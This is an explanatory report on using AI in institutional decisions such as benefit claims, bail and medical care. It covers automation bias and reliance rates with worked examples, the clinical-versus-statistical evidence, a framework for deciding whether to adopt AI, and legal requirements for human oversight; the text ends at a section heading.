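# Using AI in institutional decisions: when to adopt it, how to fit it into human judgment, and how to check the result

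## How AI enters a decision, and the errors people make with it

Institutions make decisions about large numbers of people. Courts set bail, hospitals choose treatments, welfare agencies grant and refuse claims, and firms hire. Officials and professionals used to make these decisions using a file, some rules and their own judgment. In many places a computer system now does part of the work. It may be a formula that turns a few facts into a risk score, a model that learned from past cases and recommends an outcome, or a language model that summarises the file and drafts the decision letter.

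In *decision support*, an AI system gives a score, recommendation or draft, and a person makes the formal decision. An *automated decision* takes effect without a person considering the individual case. A process has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. *Human oversight* is broader, covering any arrangement in which people watch a system and can correct, override or stop it. The phrase also has separate legal meanings. An *override* is a human decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

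Decision support is harder to distinguish from automation in practice than on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, even if a person formally approves the decision.

### The parts of a decision

An invented benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a year. To decide a housing claim, an officer first gathers evidence, including payslips, the lease and who lives at the address. The officer then predicts something the file does not settle, such as whether the claimant's income will last. The decision also requires a value judgment about how sure the agency must be before it refuses someone who may be entitled, given that it also loses money to people who are not. The agency then pays the claim or sends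 a refusal letter, and some claimants appeal.

AI can enter at any of these points. A program that reads income figures off scanned payslips gathers evidence, and a fraud score is a prediction. A cutoff in the software can settle how values are weighed without anyone noticing. If the agency refuses every claim that scores above 70 out of 100, whoever chose 70 has decided how many honest claimants to turn away to stop a dishonest one. A system that automatically suspends payments is taking action. One that summarises the file for an appeal panel is gathering evidence again, and may well repeat the original mistake if it works from the same records.

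The EDPS points out that before a support system recommends anything, it has already selected which data count as relevant and drawn inferences from them. An officer who formally makes the final decision may therefore have less to decide than it seems.

### Six ways to divide the work

Some of the cases below involve older automation rather than AI in today's sense. The division of labour between people and the system is the same, and some of the best-documented failures come from these older systems.

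The AI may give its advice before a person decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, and according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the tool's assessment.

The person can also judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate.

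When an AI sorts the queue, people still decide the cases, but the AI influences which cases reach them and how soon. Babylon Health's symptom checker did this for patients of a British general-practice service. In 2018 the health regulator reported that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Doctors have trouble catching this kind of mistake because a patient the system wrongly reassures may never come in.

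An AI that acts as a second reader checks work a person has already done. Electronic prescribing is close to this. The doctor enters a drug, and the software raises an alert if it detects a problem. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulation of such a system. When its advice was wrong, the students made more errors than they did with no support.

In the fifth arrangement, the AI decides and people review. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified threats automatically while its operators supervised. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

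Last, the AI may decide alone. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The benefits agency could use several of these at once. For example, it could approve the most straightforward claims automatically and show the officer a recommendation for the rest.

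### Naming and counting the errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use automated advice as a substitute for searching for and weighing evidence oneself. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, for example when an officer refuses a claim because the system reported undeclared income that does not exist. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument is consistent with it has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias.

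People also make the opposite error, rejecting algorithmic advice even when following it would give better results. This tendency, called *algorithm aversion*, often sets in after they have seen the algorithm fail.

To measure either tendency, the agency has to know afterwards which advice was right. Suppose its AI recommends "grant" or "refuse" on all 10,000 claims, and a careful audit finds that 9,000 of the recommendations were right and 1,000 were wrong.

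| | Officer follows | Officer rejects | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 | Under-reliance: 450 / 9,000 = 5% |
| Advice wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | Over-reliance: 600 / 1,000 = 60% |

The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong AI recommendations that people follow, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of right ones that they reject. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calculates the same rates but calls them undercorrection and overcorrection, respectively. The over-reliance rate divides the 600 wrong recommendations that staff followed by the number of wrong recommendations. An agency that divides them by all 10,000 claims instead can report that its staff wrongly followed the AI in only 6 percent of cases, but that figure mostly reflects how seldom the AI errs.

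Each claim has only two possible answers, so officers who reject wrong advice get the claim right, which brings their total to 8,550 + 400 = 8,950. That is 50 fewer than the 9,000 the AI gets right alone, because the officers corrected 400 of its errors but overrode 450 of its correct answers. Suppose the officers would have got 8,500 right without the AI. Then the agency has *augmentation*, meaning that people with AI perform better than people alone. It does not have *synergy*, which requires people with AI to perform better than both people alone and the AI alone.

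If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and *o* and *u* are the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, the combined accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). This exceeds the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *a* × *u*. At 90 percent accuracy and 60 percent over-reliance, officers must reject less than about 4.4 percent of the right advice to do better than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 99 percent and over-reliance stays the same, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent. Synergy therefore gets harder to reach as the AI improves, unless people become much more selective about when they overrule it.

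The two simple rates do not distinguish a person who gave way to bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake unaided, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. To separate them, an agency can record the person's own judgment first and count only the cases where person and AI disagreed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines both rates this way. Suppose that in 200 of the agency's 600 followed errors, the officer had already reached the same wrong answer. That leaves 800 wrong recommendations that the officer at first disagreed with. The officer switched on 400 of them, so the stricter over-reliance rate is 50 percent. Of the 22 experiments, 20 had people judge first. An agency that shows the recommendation from the start has no first judgments to compare and can calculate only the simple rates.

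### Where the ideas came from

Researchers were comparing human judgment with formulas long before AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgments with predictions that a clerk could work out by a fixed rule. He had 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they are selected. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to the passage Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl rescored the exception as a tie because its statistics had been inflated.

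In the earliest of these studies, published in 1928, the sociologist Burgess took 3,000 parole cases from Illinois and counted how many of 21 facts about each, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Meehl compared predictions based on this count with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists also left doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

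By 1996 there were 136 comparisons between clinicians and formulas. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did better in 64, the two were roughly level in 64, and the clinician did better in 8, although the clinician had more information in most of the studies. This is strong evidence about prediction, but not about the other parts of a decision. Meehl was also cautious about the range of his 1954 material, nearly all of which concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

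It also provides little evidence about people who can see the formula's answer, which is the usual situation now. In one of Meehl's studies that did touch on this, Melton had 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college entrants. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, a result of borderline significance, while poor forecasters who used the statistical table improved to the level of the good ones. In the terms above, this was augmentation for the weak counsellors, but there was no synergy.

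Engineers encountered these errors in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the field's terms. *Use* is voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to fail to monitor it and to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is designers' and managers' automation of a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

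False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute them to designers who ignore how rare the target event is. If 100 of the agency's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 of those but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones, 495 of its 585 flags are false, which gives officers some reason to ignore it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. The details here come from Skitka's account in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that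 the aid could fail but said the map and gauges never would. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted the directives. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for students who had only their instruments. A manager who looked only at the overall scores would have bought the aid without learning about these errors.

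Pilots did not do obviously better than students in a laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough to act on by itself. In a 1992 study by Mosier and others, 75 percent of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine on faulty advice, compared with 25 percent of crews with a paper checklist. Newer experiments with AI have had more mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not, and reports weaker effects among experts doing realistic tasks.

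### Saved effort or too much trust

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why people follow a machine over a gauge they know to be right. The first is that people save mental effort by relying on the machine's prompt instead of checking the gauge. The second is that they trust the machine more than its performance warrants, and may follow it even after checking the gauge.

Skitka favoured the explanation that people who obey a wrong directive have failed to check it, rather than checked it and discounted what they found, and tried to test this. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other, and chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of risk and stated reliability. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. When students could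 see both sources, they followed the more reliable one, and Skitka concluded that the explanation was right. The flight simulator study offers some support, since students there followed the aid even though they put its reliability at about 81 percent, when it was really 94.

The scenario study is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because students were told exactly how far to trust each source and so had little chance to misplace their trust.

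Saved effort makes it harder to explain why the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment deferred to the AI, because they had already formed a view. They replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which improved the estimate 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times. A sceptic can reply that it is sensible for an unsure expert to defer to a generally good system, even though the system will sometimes be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the user feels. That seems right as a definition, but the difference between 38 and 29 is weak evidence of bias in any particular case.

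Both mechanisms probably contribute. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked figures they believed an AI had extracted. They let more errors through when they had to type in the correct value for each error they flagged. People with a more favourable view of AI also let more errors through.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the officers are saving effort, the agency should make checking easy by putting the payslip next to the recommendation and allowing enough time per claim to read it. Reminding them that the AI is fallible would do little, since Skitka's students already knew that. If the officers trust the AI too much, better access to the payslip will not help, because they will read it and still defer to the AI. The agency has to correct their view of how reliable the system is, for instance by showing them its error rates on different kinds of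 claim.

Neither repair is simple. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no change in the rate of either kind of error when students worked with a second crew member, were told they must verify every directive, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. When Dzindolet and colleagues explained to people why an automated aid might make mistakes, people trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add friction by questioning the user's reasoning or giving grounds for doubting the advice.

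An agency can get some idea of which problem it has from its own logs. Effort is the more likely cause if officers who accepted a wrong recommendation never opened the payslip, and trust is more likely if they opened it and still agreed.

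## Deciding whether to use AI at all

*To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) is a guide for agencies deciding whether to use AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit, published it because most advice on responsible AI covers how to reduce a system's risks, not whether to build it. The guide has four steps, in which an agency identifies a problem, lists possible solutions, judges whether AI is viable before comparing it with the other options, and documents its reasoning for the public.

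### The problem and the baseline

Srinivasan and Laird want the agency to look for a problem in its own data, press reports and feedback from the people it serves, and to check that the problem matters. A wish to modernise does not count as a problem. The agency should then write down how bad the problem is now and what figure would count as success.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to avoid paying improper claims, whether the claimant lied or made a mistake. Of its 10,000 claims a year, 1,000 are improper. Each improper claim it misses costs €2,000. Each valid claim it wrongly stops costs €4,000, counting the appeal and the harm to a household that cannot pay its rent. Without AI, staff catch 500 improper claims and wrongly stop 270 valid ones. The 500 they miss cost €1 million and the 270 they wrongly stop cost €1.08 million, for a total of €2.08 million a year.

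The agency's ordinary records show which claims officers stopped, and appeals reveal some of the mistakes, but neither shows the 500 improper claims that nobody noticed. To estimate that number, the agency has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the claims it paid. Without this estimate, it will not be able to tell later whether an AI system improved anything.

The baseline should also include the option of paying every claim without checking. The agency would then lose 1,000 × €2,000 = €2 million, slightly less than it loses now. More people would probably submit improper claims once they learned that nobody checked, so the agency still has reason to keep the checks. But the comparison suggests that most of the current checks' value lies in deterrence. It also suggests that wrong stops are at least as big a problem as missed fraud, so a project that aimed only to catch more fraud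 would ignore the larger part of the losses.

### Options that need no AI

Srinivasan and Laird list several alternatives to machine learning for addressing fraud. An agency can write simple rules that pick out anomalies, or buy software that helps staff review claims. It can focus on prevention and education instead of detection. It can also tighten security, for instance by using two-factor authentication to stop people claiming in someone else's name. Keeping the current process is also an option.

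Preventing improper claims looks worthwhile on the agency's figures. Suppose many improper claims come from people who misunderstand a question about who lives at the address, and a clearer form prevents 200 of these claims. If staff still catch half of the remaining 800, they miss 400 instead of 500. That saves €200,000 a year without stopping any more valid claims.

An agency that spends money on a better model has less to spend on hiring more investigators or reaching more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) derives conditions under which better predictions add more to welfare than wider access to a programme does. Agencies rarely compare the two options because they usually pay for the model and the extra programme places from different budgets.

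AI options also differ in how much they leave to the machine. In 2023 New York City released a chatbot to advise small businesses, and it sometimes told users that illegal practices by landlords, including discrimination, were allowed. Srinivasan and Laird describe a more limited design in which a language model only interprets the question and selects an answer that staff have already written.

### Why an accurate-looking system can lose money

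A vendor now offers the agency an AI system that flags 800 of the 1,000 improper claims and 900 of the 9,000 valid ones. The vendor can truthfully say that the system catches 80 percent of improper claims, while staff catch 50 percent, and that it clears 90 percent of valid claims. But if the agency stopped every claim the system flagged, the agency's costs would nearly double.

| | Improper claims caught | Valid claims wrongly stopped | Cost of missed claims | Cost of wrong stops | Total cost |
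|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 0 | €2.0m | €0 | €2.0m |
| Staff alone | 500 | 270 | €1.0m | €1.08m | €2.08m |
| Act on every AI flag | 800 | 900 | €0.4m | €3.6m | €4.0m |

The flags are often wrong partly because improper claims are rare, and Parasuraman and Riley identified such rarity as a cause of false alarms. Valid claims outnumber improper ones nine to one, and only 800 of the 1,700 flags, or 47 percent, are correct.

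The cost of mistakes explains the rest. Stopping a claim saves €2,000 if the claim is improper and costs €4,000 if it is valid. If *p* is the chance that a flag is right, acting on it saves money only when *p* × 2,000 is larger than (1 − *p*) × 4,000, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. Because only 47 percent of flags are right, the agency loses almost €1,200 on the average flag. The officers' own stops are right 65 percent of the time (500 out of 770), just under two-thirds, so relying on them loses slightly more money than paying every claim.

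The agency would not have noticed this from the AI's overall accuracy. The AI gets 8,900 of the 10,000 claims right, and 89 percent seems respectable, although the agency would be right 90 percent of the time if it simply paid every claim.

The agency can use the same arithmetic to set a target for the vendor. If the system still caught 800 improper claims, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 420 valid ones to beat the staff, less than half the present number. Officers could also lower the cost by checking each flag before acting, though how much would depend on how well they tell correct flags from wrong ones.

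The answer also depends on the €4,000 assigned to a wrongly stopped claim, which is a value judgment. If the agency set that figure below about €950, the AI would do better than the staff. An agency that counted only its own administrative costs might well set it that low and conclude that the system was worth buying. Someone should have to defend the figure in public before anyone signs a contract.

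At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. According to Srinivasan and Laird, the system led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than 550,000 of them legitimate. Fewer than half of the stops were right, much as in the invented agency. The department was under real pressure from fraud, and these figures do not show how much fraud the system prevented. Even so, at the invented agency's prices, a system with that record would lose money however much fraud it caught, because each stop would cost more on average than it saved.

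### The case against predicting what people will do

The California system checked claims for existing problems. Other systems predict what a person will do later, and some researchers think institutions should avoid them by default. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, but not software that applies fixed eligibility rules or a model that learns to grade essays by copying past graders.

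Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise, and that better engineering cannot easily fix the causes.

Wang and colleagues' first complaint about accuracy is that the model often predicts the wrong thing. Nobody can observe every crime, so tools for courts predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. They cite a similar problem with ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care. It predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for needs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and still cost little.

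The training data may also be misleading. One hospital model predicted a low risk of readmission for patients with asthma, but those patients did well because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about release before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

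Some outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for courts, uses 137 facts about a defendant, yet a simple model that uses two facts does nearly as well, and so do people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The health software company Epic advertised an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random one who does not, so guessing at random scores 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63.

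If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that means the same thing in both groups will generally produce different rates of false alarms. This is a mathematical constraint, so developers have to choose which kind of fairness to give up. Wang and colleagues found that developers seldom explain their choice.

People need a way to contest decisions, and proper explanations and appeals reduce some of the efficiency gained from using AI. Using an algorithm, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data that the parents could not correct. People also adapt to what a system rewards. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

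The most fundamental objection is that even good predictions don't show which interventions will work. A college may correctly identify two students who are likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because he is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first student enrolled but won't help the second. A prediction can also change the outcome, as when a high risk score leads to higher bail, which makes reoffending more likely. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) makes the same point and urges institutions to design and evaluate the whole intervention instead of an isolated prediction task.

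Wang and colleagues tested their seven objections on eight widely used systems and found at least some evidence for all 56 combinations. They conclude that developers and the institutions that deploy such systems should have to justify them, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. But in more than half the combinations the evidence is partial or circumstantial, sometimes because it comes from a related product and sometimes because companies disclose so little. The evidence also comes from systems built before 2023. Newer models can extract more information from a file, but the file still can't include future events.

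### The comparison with human judgment

Economists who favour these tools compare them with the human decisions they would replace. Judges have to decide whom to release with or without an algorithm, and their decisions also rest on predictions, so a tool with serious faults could still be an improvement.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested this on bail decisions in New York City. Researchers can see what released defendants went on to do, but not what jailed defendants would have done. To get around this, they used the differences between judges, some of whom are much more lenient than others even though cases reach them more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The lenient judges had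 released everyone the algorithm left free, so the researchers knew the outcomes and could compare them with the stricter judges' results.

In a simulation of the full policy, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

Later work has similar findings. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, in Courthouse News, reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education by dividing the benefit to the public by the net cost to the government. The result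 was infinite in all four fields, meaning that the algorithms more than paid for themselves. They conclude that governments should spend much more on developing and testing these systems, but not that governments should roll them out.

Several objections to predictive optimization also apply to judges. Judges cannot observe undetected crimes or see the future, and they may treat groups unequally without leaving a record. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and often biased. So the economists seem to have the stronger argument when an institution must choose between the same two actions in every case and has a reasonable measure of the outcome.

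Their comparison considers only two actions, though, jail and release. Wang and colleagues point to research showing that reminding people of their court date reduces failures to appear. A bail algorithm sorts people more accurately into jail and release, but sending a reminder isn't one of its options. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and others described "prediction policy problems", decisions that require only a forecast. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is one, since the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues dispute that paper and say they have not found a real policy problem that works this way.

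The earlier paper's main example was a proposal to withhold hip and knee replacements from the patients most likely to die within a year, who would gain little from surgery. Applied to the riskiest 10 percent, the rule would avert 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived longer, or nearly four for each one averted. Wang and colleagues doubt that this error rate is acceptable, and argue that nobody can set the threshold without hearing from the people affected. The economists can answer that no operation is wasted, because each one withheld goes to someone else with a better chance of benefiting. This holds only if patients at lower risk do benefit more, and the model does not estimate the benefit.

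The bail result also comes from a simulation in which the algorithm decides, whereas a judge in a real court would see the score and could depart from it. Good results from a careful research model are also little evidence that a particular commercial product will work, as the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis tool found. The institution therefore needs to test the product on its own cases and compare it with its own staff, using the costs it has already written down.

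This debate only partly applies to the agency's system. Whether a claim is improper is a fact about the present, and an officer can check it by looking at a lease or calling an employer. The agency has more reason to trust AI with that question than with a forecast of whether a claimant will still have a job in six months, mainly because it can find out fairly quickly when the answer was wrong.

### Four criteria and the answers that should stop a project

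The third step in the guide by Srinivasan and Laird judges an AI option on evidence, data, organisational readiness and risk. For each criterion they list red flags that should halt work, at least until the agency has done more research. The main ones come to this:

| Criterion | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Neither the agency nor the vendor can show that the system works for this task, or what it does better than the alternatives |
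| Data | Nobody has checked the data for bias, the law or the original purpose of collection rules out this use, or the model relies on a risky stand-in for what the agency wants to know |
| Readiness | The agency has no process for vetting and monitoring AI, no staff who can question a vendor, or serious opposition from employees or claimants |
| Risk | The agency has not decided how much harm it will accept, or has no workable plan for reducing the harms it has found |

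A vendor's refusal to answer questions is a warning sign, even if the vendor calls the information proprietary. Agencies can fix most of these faults, for instance by hiring someone or running a test. But an agency should permanently abandon a system that would break the law, however much risk it is willing to tolerate.

On evidence, the benefits agency already has its answer for this version of the system. The 1,700 flags fail the cost test.

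The next worry would be the data, because a fraud model usually learns from past investigations, which cover only the people officers chose to investigate. If officers looked harder at foreign-born claimants, they found more errors among them, and the model will treat foreign birth, or something associated with it, as a sign of fraud.

Amsterdam tried to deal with this problem in Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted the training data. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications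 that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. Amsterdam had spent years on a system it never used widely, but it had given applicants a protection that California's claimants lacked, by setting up a trial that could fail and accepting the result.

Readiness is easy to overlook because it has little to do with the model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large national school system that worked technically and then stalled. One estimated young pupils' body measurements from photographs, as a screening aid. The team had an early model within two months but needed over six more months to collect data from additional schools, because each site required approval and coordination and the school calendar limited when the team could visit. The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling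 behind. Before allowing a wider rollout, reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, rules to keep children from being stigmatised, and a formal process for referring flagged children to someone qualified to help.

Legara and colleagues use these cases to derive five things to check in the receiving institution: whether the system fits its approvals and daily work, whether it can get the data, whether it has qualified people to oversee the outputs, whether it can pay for maintenance after the pilot, and whether the legal basis is clear. They do not combine these into a score. An unresolved question about the legality of sharing data may block a project, while a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot. The cases illustrate the framework but do not test it, because the framework came from them.

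The benefits agency would find the question about qualified people hard to answer. Its officers now stop 770 claims a year. The AI would give them 1,700 flags to examine, on top of the claims they already find suspicious on their own. If the agency planned to pay for the system by cutting officers, it would lose the people it needs to examine those flags.

### Why organisations drop AI projects

Most of the guidance assumes that an organisation will weigh these matters before it builds anything. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems in practice. They reviewed the literature and sorted the reasons into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback or resistance from the people involved, development problems, legal concerns, internal dynamics, and lack of resources. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

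The first set came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved an abandoned system. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 of these. Pressure from the public, experts or journalists contributed in about half, and legal concerns in about four in ten. Lack of resources played a part in only four. In 85 percent of cases, the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it.

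In a survey, practitioners described 12 AI projects that their organisations had dropped and 5 that had gone ahead when, in the respondent's view, they should not have. Development problems played a part in 14 of the 17 cases, and resources and internal dynamics in 9 each. Ethical concerns came up in 3 and legal concerns in 1. Some teams lacked reliable examples of the right answer to train on, and others found that buying a product was cheaper than building one.

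The contrast comes partly from the sources Chappidi and Singh used. A database of controversies misses projects abandoned early for lack of data, because they don't make the news. The survey can't show how common each reason is either, since it had only 28 usable responses from people recruited through professional networks. Still, it seems plausible that projects abandoned early mostly end for ordinary reasons, while ethical objections tend to come after launch, when the system has already affected people. An agency that wants to hear those objections sooner has to ask for them.

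Most survey respondents reported having no formal process for deciding whether to proceed. In one project that went ahead, a respondent had warned that the system would make things up, but the client wanted an AI solution first.

### Recording the reasons

The last step in Srinivasan and Laird's guide is to publish the decision. In a dated, plain-language statement, the agency should describe the problem, the alternatives it considered, what it found on each of the four criteria and why it chose as it did. They suggest treating approval as "yes, for now" and reconsidering it before launch and again during use, so that money already spent does not become a reason to continue. They also encourage agencies to consider publishing decisions against AI, which would save others from repeating the work.

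Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, built a similar step into a toolkit for companies that must comply with the European Union's AI law. Before a team defines what its system is for, it has to identify the best current practice, with or without technology, and explain what AI would add. The toolkit also includes examples of "exit doors", cases in which a company decided against AI, such as one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. These examples may help a junior employee more than another list of principles would, because they show that other firms have said no.

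A written record of the decision not to use AI matters because dropped projects often return. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents from their count because the organisation had only paused the system, moved it elsewhere or brought it back after changing a feature. Many of the survey respondents also expected their organisations to try again if they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reopen a project.

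The benefits agency could write a short entry recording that it rejected a system whose errors would have cost €4.0 million a year, compared with €2.08 million for its staff's errors, and chose instead to rewrite the claim form and audit a sample of paid claims. It will reconsider if the vendor can show, on a random sample of the agency's own claims, that the system catches 80 percent of improper claims while wrongly flagging fewer than 4 percent of valid ones. At those rates, the system would wrongly stop at most 360 claims, and the total cost would fall to about €1.84 million, less than the cost of either the staff's errors or paying every claim.

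## What the law permits and requires

An institution that still wants to use an AI system after this exercise must check whether the law allows it. Legal rules can forbid a use, require a person to make the decision, require people to oversee the system, or give the person affected a right to an explanation and a review. Several of these rules can apply to the same project. If the benefits agency is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits how far it can automate decisions on claims, and the main duties of the EU's AI Act will apply from December 2027.

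### Forbidden uses and decisions reserved for people

Outright bans are rare, and they often still allow AI that a person supervises. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile of them or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Washington State lets government agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, provided that high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". That law is one of 41 policies that Green (2022) surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

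Other rules allow institutions to use AI but require a person to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may decide whether the treatment is necessary. The Act does not set a minimum time for this decision, although a doctor can sign off on one very quickly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

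Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, sorts systems into four levels by the impact their decisions could have. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, the process at the two highest levels must include specific points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers technology that only assists an official's judgment, so an agency cannot avoid the directive by having someone sign the result.

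The Pentagon chose a looser standard for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, and the judgment may lie in deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch the weapon on. "Appropriate" can therefore mean very little human judgment about an individual target, and an outsider would have trouble showing that a commander had exercised too little. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend a site against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and that description fits the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

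### When a score counts as the decision

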